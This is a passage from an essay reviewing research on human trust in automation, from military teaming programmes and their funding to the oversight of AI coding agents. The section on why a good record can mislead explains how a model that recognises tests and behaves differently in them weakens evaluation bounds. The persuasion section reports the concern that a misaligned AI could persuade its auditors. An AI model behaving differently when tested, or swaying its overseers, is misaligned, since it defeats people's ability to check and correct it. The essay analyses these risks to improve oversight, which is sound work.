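Konaev and colleagues write in their 2021 study that in a convoy with some unmanned trucks, the remaining soldiers would have to do more of the watching and deciding. They also cite evidence that people make more automation bias errors when their workload is higher. Cutting the crew could therefore cause the overtrust that the research is supposed to prevent.

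The Pentagon had also committed to teaming before much of this research began. Defense One traces ACE to a strategy adopted in 2014, based on the expectation that people paired with machines would outfight machines alone. Supporters pointed to chess, where even mediocre players with computers had beaten the best humans and the best machines playing alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. Experiments on teaming should therefore compare the team with the machine alone and the person alone, because improving a team is pointless if one of its members would do better without the other.

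Military funders have nevertheless paid for some tests that teaming could fail, such as the Navy's comparison of a software pilot with human ones.

### Which results become public

Secrecy most affects results about real weapons. Officials withheld how often ACE's software won its dogfights, and the Defense Science Board's full report on the Patriot remains classified. Outsiders therefore know much more about how students trust simulated drones than about how crews trust live missiles.

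Some other results come from companies with an interest in them. For instance, BAE Systems reported the performance of the CAML software it had built. The figures may be correct, but an independent evaluator would make them more convincing. XAI had one, the Naval Research Laboratory. When the Pentagon announced CaTE, the official in charge said there was "opportunity for industry to play" a part, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on ‘calibrated trust’ in AI*. Companies can help testers understand how their systems fail, but they shouldn't set the criteria for passing.

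Researchers have published many disappointing results from military programmes. Army researchers reported that extra information made RoboLeader's users more complacent. Pynadath and colleagues reported that the teams with their own AI adviser had the lowest scores in the ASIST experiment. DARPA's programme manager reported that explanations could make performance worse. Funders evidently don't suppress every such result, but published studies can't show how many others stayed private. Someone could estimate this by comparing the share of military awards that led to public results with the share for a civilian agency such as the National Science Foundation.

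### The case against military funding

To study AI research more broadly, Widder and colleagues collected 7,187 documents from Pentagon calls for proposals issued between 2007 and 2023, used software to search and group them, and read a selection closely. They conclude that the label "basic research" lets academics think of their work as separate from war while the calls steer it towards military uses. For example, the 2024 call for one fellowship invites "blue sky" research and quotes a definition of basic research as work without specific applications in mind, but also requires the work to relate to long-term national security needs.

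Widder and colleagues also identify a pattern they call "one small problem", in which a funding call praises a technique's success, names an obstacle to using it in war, and asks researchers to remove the obstacle. Trust can be the obstacle, as in a 2022 DARPA call that described it as "key to DoD's success in adoption of autonomy". Widder and colleagues argue that talk of human-machine teaming reassures people that humans will stay in control, and so makes it easier to justify automating weapons further.

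The calls frame distrust of a weapon as an obstacle to overcome. It may be one, but it may also be a reason not to build the weapon. Research on calibration can support a decision not to build a system that proves unreliable. It can't address the objection that machines shouldn't choose targets however reliable they are, and a programme meant to speed adoption is unlikely to consult people who hold that view.

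The evidence is weaker on how much the calls changed what scientists did. A call shows what an agency hoped to fund, not which projects it chose or what they found. Widder and colleagues call their analysis indicative and say that studying the resulting contracts would deepen it. They also acknowledge that academics influenced the calls, where new techniques appeared shortly after becoming popular in academia. In some calls from 2017 and 2018, agencies criticised the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, and in several they barred it altogether, which suggests that promoting AI was not their only interest.

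Dependence on military money could discourage criticism. Widder and colleagues report that Carnegie Mellon University, which hosts CaTE, gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Pentagon. Gururaja, who worked at Carnegie Mellon, was critical nonetheless, and acknowledged that the military partly funded his other research.

Heather Roff and David Danks, as summarised by Konaev and colleagues, raise a different objection. People learn to trust each other through repeated dealings that reveal their values and preferences, but a weapon that keeps learning may change after soldiers have got to know it. The battlefield is "a dangerous place to be figuring out" its new preferences, and a display of its past reliability would help little. The armed forces could freeze the software during missions and retest it after each update, which would make the weapon more predictable but unable to adapt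 during a fight.

Defenders of military funding can point to work that would have been hard to do without it. The Air Force gave researchers access to F-16 pilots for three years, while many civilian experiments last an hour or two. The Army paid for Hawley's work on how its own training had encouraged overtrust in the Patriot. Arizona State University has made data from the ASIST experiments public, so other researchers can check and reuse them. These examples suggest that military sponsors don't fund only reassuring research, though their choice of questions may still be biased.

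### Do civilian funders behave differently?

Airlines, car makers and AI companies all gain when people rely on their machines. They differ most clearly from the military in what outsiders can see and in who counts as affected.

Civil aviation has paid for important research on overtrust, including the NASA-supported work that introduced the term "automation bias". NASA also runs a confidential system for pilots and air traffic controllers to report near misses, and anyone can search the resulting database. Aviation companies want smaller crews too, and have proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned research on whether this would be as safe as having two. The researchers concluded in 2025 that equal safety could not be sufficiently demonstrated. The agency had paid to test the smaller crew itself,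 not just ways to support it, and it published the unwelcome result.

Car makers need buyers, so researchers often survey people about whether they would ride in or buy a self-driving car. "Acceptance" has much the same role in this research as "warfighter trust" has in DARPA's. But researchers have also studied pedestrians, for example by testing whether a signal on the car helps them decide when to cross. California also long required companies testing self-driving cars to report how often a human driver took over, which gave the public a crude measure of safety.

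AI companies have an even more direct interest in people using their products, since many sell subscriptions. Some have still published findings unfavorable to those products. In 2021 researchers from the University of Washington and Microsoft reported that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. But outsiders seldom see the companies' records of how millions of people respond to their models' mistakes.

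All these funders therefore want autonomous systems to be adopted. But regulators and lawsuits can force civilian companies to disclose failures, while armed forces can often keep theirs secret. People harmed by a weapon also have much less influence over its maker than pedestrians have over a car company.

### Faster fielding and fewer testers

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader). The latest budget request would cut its funding by two thirds. If the number of systems to test also doubled, the office would have about a quarter as many staff for each one.

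Meanwhile, the Pentagon is under orders to adopt AI faster, and its new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Vincent quotes the command's mission to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap unmanned systems. The milestones Vincent lists for the team setting up the command are administrative: choosing a commander, creating careers in robotics and seeking new legal powers. None concerns testing or operators' trust, although a one-page memo wouldn't necessarily mention either.

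It isn't clear whether trust research has shrunk as well. The Air Force's basic research office was still inviting proposals on trust in 2026, but that doesn't show how much money will follow. Research can also continue but go unused if nobody has time to test crews before a system enters service. The team benchmarks in Senator Kelly's bill would require more staff than the testing office can now spare.

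## Which findings carry over to overseeing frontier AI?

Most findings about how people behave carry over to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the agents built on them. People still check less when failures are rare, and an explanation can lead them to accept a mistake. Findings that depend on how the machine behaves carry over less well, because an AI agent does many kinds of work, may change from month to month and can generate arguments for its own answers.

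Much of the recent evidence comes from programmers who use coding agents, which are programs built on language models that write code and run commands on the user's computer, often after asking for permission. The programmer has to decide whether to approve each request unread, much as Shaw's students did with their drones' labels.

### What the military experiments assumed

The military experiments typically gave the machine one narrow task, such as labelling vehicles. A coding agent may plan a program, write it, test it and delete old files in one session, and it may be much better at some of these tasks than at others. Its user therefore needs to judge how far to trust it with each one. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, who rated how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities, from planning to testing. Differences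 between developers explained about 28 percent of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities only 2 percent. Many developers may therefore trust their agents about equally with every activity. But neither factor explained the other 70 percent of the variation, and some of it could come from developers who have good reasons to trust their agents with different activities.

Errors in the experiments also tended to come to light quickly, for instance when a drone's route led off the map. A chatbot's errors often don't. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had an AI model classify 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79 percent of those that went wrong, the user gave no sign of a problem, though some users may have noticed the mistake and simply left. When the researchers gave 2,000 of the same questions to newer models,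 the models failed much less often, but most of the remaining failures were again invisible. (A single question gives the user no chance to object, so that second result is weaker.)

In the experiments, the machine's reliability stayed the same unless the experimenter changed it. The company behind an AI agent can replace its model at any time, and an improvement can leave a careful user trusting the agent too little. The Decoder's report on Anthropic's usage data from February 2026 lists continual product improvements as one likely reason Anthropic's coding agent now works more independently.

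Finally, most of the machines did not adapt to the person supervising them. Shaw's program would have given a vehicle the same label whoever was looking. A few experimental systems estimated their operator's trust, but a language model can adapt everything it writes to its reader. Companies also train models on people's preferences between answers. People tend to prefer longer and more detailed answers (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*), so this training can reward a model for sounding right as well as for being right.

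### Which findings survive

These differences affect some findings much more than others:

| Finding from the military research | Does it carry over? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reported trust and reliance often differ | Yes | Most developers worry about what agents might do, yet most often approve some actions without close review |
| Attention fades when failures are rare | Yes | People catch fewer dangerous commands after approving many safe ones |
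| Explanations can raise acceptance of errors | Yes | Written arguments can do this too, though they also help people accept right answers |
| Practice with failures helps | With changes | Practice has to include errors that set off no alarm, and to keep up with new models |
| A machine's stated confidence helps people decide | With changes | It has to be accurate, and language models are often overconfident |
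| One person can supervise only so many machines | With changes | Checking takes longer as agents produce more work |
| People learn a machine's faults through long use | No | The faults differ between tasks and can change with each version |
| A long run without failures shows that a machine is reliable | Not by itself | The model may behave differently when it recognises a test |

A confidence display helped pilots deal with icing because it was accurate enough to act on. Language models are often overconfident, especially on questions that need specialised knowledge, according to Xiong and colleagues (cited in Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*). An overseer is likely to need the most help on those questions.

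How many machines a person can supervise still depends on neglect time and interaction time, but for coding agents the two tend to rise together. If an agent works alone for 30 minutes and its user needs 30 minutes to check the result, the fan-out is 30 ÷ 30 + 1 = 2. If a newer agent works alone for an hour and writes twice as much code, which takes an hour to check, the fan-out is still 2. The user can supervise more agents only by checking each one's work less thoroughly or finding a faster way to check it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69 percent of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce. Although 83 percent found that agents reduced their workload, 63 percent rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

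### Reported trust and actual approvals

Most developers in the survey were very or extremely concerned about agents leaking secrets (68 percent) or running unsafe commands (62 percent). Yet 64 percent often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 61 percent among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code and 67 percent among the others, which was not a significant difference. Reading the code can't make up for approving a command unread, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

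These are self-reports, and the sample wasn't representative. Records of actual use also show very high approval. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show overtrust, since an ideal reviewer would approve 99 percent of requests if 99 percent were safe. Users also reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, so they don't approve everything by reflex. They may read plans more closely than commands, or the plans may need changing more often.

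An experiment can separate good approvals from bad ones. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers use a coding agent to write short functions. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

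Participants' own ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. These averaged 4.14 out of 5 when participants fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it, although a rating was useful mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings. Gaze, heart rate and breathing didn't reliably distinguish the two outcomes, which adds to the doubts about the sensors the Army tried on soldiers.

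### Attention when failures are rare

People watching for a signal detect it less often as it becomes rarer and as they watch longer. This pattern is well documented, and *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) starts from it. Anthropic's data on permission requests fit the pattern. The company hired 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

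Anthropic published this result while replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people approve commands carelessly. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. People who approve quickly may reach 50 requests sooner, which could explain part of the decline. But even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands on their own projects, they would still approve most of them.

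Approval habits also change over months of use. New users of Claude Code let it run without asking permission in about 20 percent of sessions, and The Decoder reports that the share rises with experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to company records that Wu and colleagues cite. They may have stopped approving each step in order to watch the agent's general direction, which could be a better use of their attention. Or they may have become complacent about commands and interrupt for other reasons. To tell which, researchers would need to know whether users interrupt when the agent is making a mistake, just as they would need to know when a pilot looks up from her other work.

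The survey gives some reason for concern. In 48 of 77 comparisons between an activity and a type of action, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. They didn't report using more safeguards to compensate.

### Explanations written by language models

Two experiments have tested how written reasons affect people's responses to a language model's right and wrong answers. Kim and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with prewritten answers attributed to a fictional chatbot. Palod and colleagues, whose funders include DARPA and the Office of Naval Research, asked people to judge answers to science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited people who knew the basics but probably couldn't solve the problems themselves, and put 25 in each group.

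| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: answer alone | 67% | 78% |
| Kim and colleagues: answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Kim and colleagues: answer and links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Palod and colleagues: answer alone | 60% | 54% |
| Palod and colleagues: answer and argument for it | 74% | 58% |
| Palod and colleagues: answer and the model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
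| Palod and colleagues: answer and arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

(Kim's participants accepted wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

In both experiments, an argument for the answer made people somewhat more likely to accept wrong answers, but it increased their acceptance of right answers by more. Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and displays of reasoning persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures are more favorable to explanations than this conclusion suggests, because people who saw the model's full reasoning accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. The military finding therefore carries over as a warning about what explanations can do, and designers still have to test each kind of explanation.

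People were less likely to accept wrong answers when they were given sources than when they were given explanations, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. But when people got both, they accepted 77 percent of the wrong answers, which undid most of the benefit of sources. Arguments for and against an answer also look promising, but the improvement over the answer alone was about seven percentage points, which could easily be chance with roughly 100 judgments of wrong answers in each group.

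When an agent carries out many steps, a sensible plan can also hide a mistake in one of them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to check answers from a web-search agent. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Participants recognised 39 percent of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the tasks differed between displays.

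The researchers then built a fuller version of the list and tested it on 12 people. It helped them find errors faster, which would have looked like success if speed were the only measure. But their accuracy did not meaningfully change, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

### Practice with failures

Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment saw how their first three solutions had done before they started the next three. They fixed 28 percent of the silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second. In both rounds, they did some extra checking in about 92 percent of the tasks with these defects, but they recognised the defect in 31 percent of those tasks in the first round and 54 percent in the second. Their second-round checks exposed the defect more often, and they were less likely to misread the result.

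The experiment had no comparison group that went without feedback, so it can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. At least one participant had also begun to suspect a trap. Participants got better at catching defects, but their confidence hardly changed, so they were no better at knowing when they had missed one.

The benefit of encountering a failure may also be brief. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a failure the automatic checks had caught, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

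Hearing about failures seems to help less than experiencing them. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70 percent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. A clear gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

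Skill in the subject may matter more than experience with agents. In the experiment, Python beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent. People who had used agents more did no better. The beginner group had only six members and the advanced group seven, but the result makes sense, because a person has to know what correct code does to notice that something is missing.

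Training for overseers should therefore include silent defects in work they understand. The defects also have to vary, since participants fixed 75 percent of the defects in one task but only 8 percent in another. Someone who practised on the first kind could finish the course overconfident about the second.

### Why a good record can mislead

Suppose testers check an agent 1,000 times and find no failures. By the same rule that applies to test flights, they can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3 percent (3 ÷ 1,000). An agent that takes 2,000 actions a week could still make up to six serious mistakes a week.

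The calculation assumes that the 1,000 checks are representative of real use. A vehicle-recognition program cannot treat a test photograph differently from a real one, but a language model may recognise a test and behave differently. If it behaves well in all 1,000 checks but recognises 950 of them as tests, only the other 50 give evidence about real use. The bound is then about 3 ÷ 50, or 6 percent, which is 20 times higher. If the model recognises every check, there is no bound. Running more checks of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because the testers don't know how many the model has recognised.

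A user's own experience can mislead her even when the agent behaves the same everywhere. Suppose it leaves a silent defect in 10 of every 100 tasks and she catches four, about the share caught in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Unless the other six cause trouble later, she will believe the agent succeeds 96 percent of the time, when the true figure is 90 percent. If she then checks less and catches only two, the agent will seem to have improved to 98 percent, which appears to justify checking even less.

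To break this cycle, someone has to look for errors that the user missed. A team could pick a small random sample of approved work each week and have a skilled reviewer check it thoroughly. Once the reviewer has found enough errors, the team could estimate how often the user accepts wrong work and how often the agent produces it. In the survey, only 20 percent of developers reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

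### Models that know more than their overseers

In many military experiments, the operator could recognise a mistake by checking. Mercado's participants had an intelligence report that the agent lacked, and Shaw's students could look at the photograph. But an overseer of a frontier model may be unable to judge its answer even after reading it carefully.

She may then judge the answer by how it looks. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated language models' answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. A wrong answer can have all three. In the exam experiment, among people who saw only the model's answer, those who claimed to know the solution judged it correctly 80 percent of the time, while those who couldn't solve the problem were right 47 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. These subgroups were small, but people who can only guess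 whether an answer is right can't calibrate their trust in the model.

Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment sometimes told the agent to check its own code. This can help if the user asks about a specific risk and understands the reply. But in 23 of the 71 tasks with silent defects, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check everything, and they fixed a defect that way only once.

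### Models that can persuade their overseers

A language model can argue with an operator who doubts its answer, which a drone's recognition program can't do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how well models persuade people. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and prepared for them.

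In a second study, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI still did 4.1 points better, but the difference disappeared when the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages. The debaters averaged 54 words a reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the unrestricted AI averaged 294 words and replied almost instantly. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can supply. In another study, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did.

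Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with goals its developers didn't intend could persuade the people who audit it, but they didn't test this. Their participants were members of the public discussing politics, whereas reviewers have test results, a reason for suspicion and responsibility for catching errors. Persuasion can also help an overseer when the model is right and she is wrong. Still, a reviewer who has to assess many plausible claims faces the same imbalance as the debaters, because the model can write claims faster than she can check them.

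Limiting the length of an agent's justifications might reduce that imbalance, although the restricted AI still matched the coached debaters. Before reading the agent's case, reviewers could also decide what evidence they need. Researchers could test both ideas by having a model argue for right and wrong answers and measuring how often trained reviewers accept each.

### Does the idea of trust get in the way?

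Michaela Benk, who also led the review of 1,156 studies of trust in AI, and Kacper Sokol argue that trust is the wrong place to start and that researchers use trust calibration far beyond the problems it suits. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), they imagine a hiker who asks an AI which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The AI correctly recommends the shorter one. The hiker follows it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures her head. Her trust in the AI's answer was well placed, but she might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone more experienced.

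The argument rests on a distinction between small-world and large-world problems. In a small-world problem, people know the possible choices and outcomes, and can at least in principle find out the probabilities. In a large-world problem, they may not know all the outcomes or even what they want. Benk and Sokol accept that calibrating trust is useful in small worlds. They object to its use in large ones because it requires three things that may be missing:

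- a right answer against which to judge the machine
- a standard that stays the same, even though talking to an AI may change what a person wants
- a settled list of goals and options

Henrique and Santos illustrate the first requirement. They measure miscalibration as the reward a team would have earned from the best choices minus the reward it earned. This measure works for past decisions with known outcomes, such as a lab-confirmed diagnosis, but not for a choice between two designs for a new program.

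Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked a web agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Daily prices varied, and the three participants who noticed wanted to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. In other tasks, some people changed their goal after seeing what the agent found. A single rate of right and wrong answers therefore couldn't have measured how well those people supervised the agent.

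Benk and Sokol want AI not only to recommend an option but also to help people clarify their goals and choose a way of deciding. Alignment in both directions here means that the person and the AI each adjust as they work out what the problem is. Benk and Sokol admit that judging the process instead of the outcome is hard, since most people would be reluctant to call the hiker's choice a success. They also consider the objection that researchers could solve the problem by defining trust calibration more precisely, and reply that such definitions assume the decision problem is already settled.

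Their argument shows that calibrated trust isn't enough for a good decision. It supports their title less well, because they present no experiment in which attention to trust made the decisions of people and AI worse. An overseer also faces many small-world questions, such as whether a command will delete the only copy of a database. That question has a right answer, and if a person approves the command without reading it, trust research describes the problem well.

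Defenders of trust research also argue that it remains the strongest evidence about human overseers. It offers decades of experiments in which the researchers knew when the machine was wrong, and its main findings about attention and explanations have reappeared with language models. Rival approaches have little comparable data on whether people catch mistakes. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, a study of developers, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) build on earlier oversight research but see large gaps in it, because most of it is either conceptual or consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

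In practice, people overseeing AI do much more than accept or reject its output. In the coding sessions collected for *SWE-chat* (2026), users interrupted the agent in 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns and pushed back after about 46 percent of prompts. These interventions don't guarantee good oversight. Users pushed back about equally often whether or not the agent wrote all the code, but code written entirely by the agent introduced security flaws at more than three times the rate of code people and agents wrote together.

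The defenders' view holds when an agent asks for permission, but Benk and Sokol are right about much of the work around that request. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in, 65 percent said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 51 percent said it had changed more than they asked for, and only 34 percent cited a risky command. A trust experiment that tells participants exactly what the machine should do can't show how well people handle the first of these problems, because the task is already settled.
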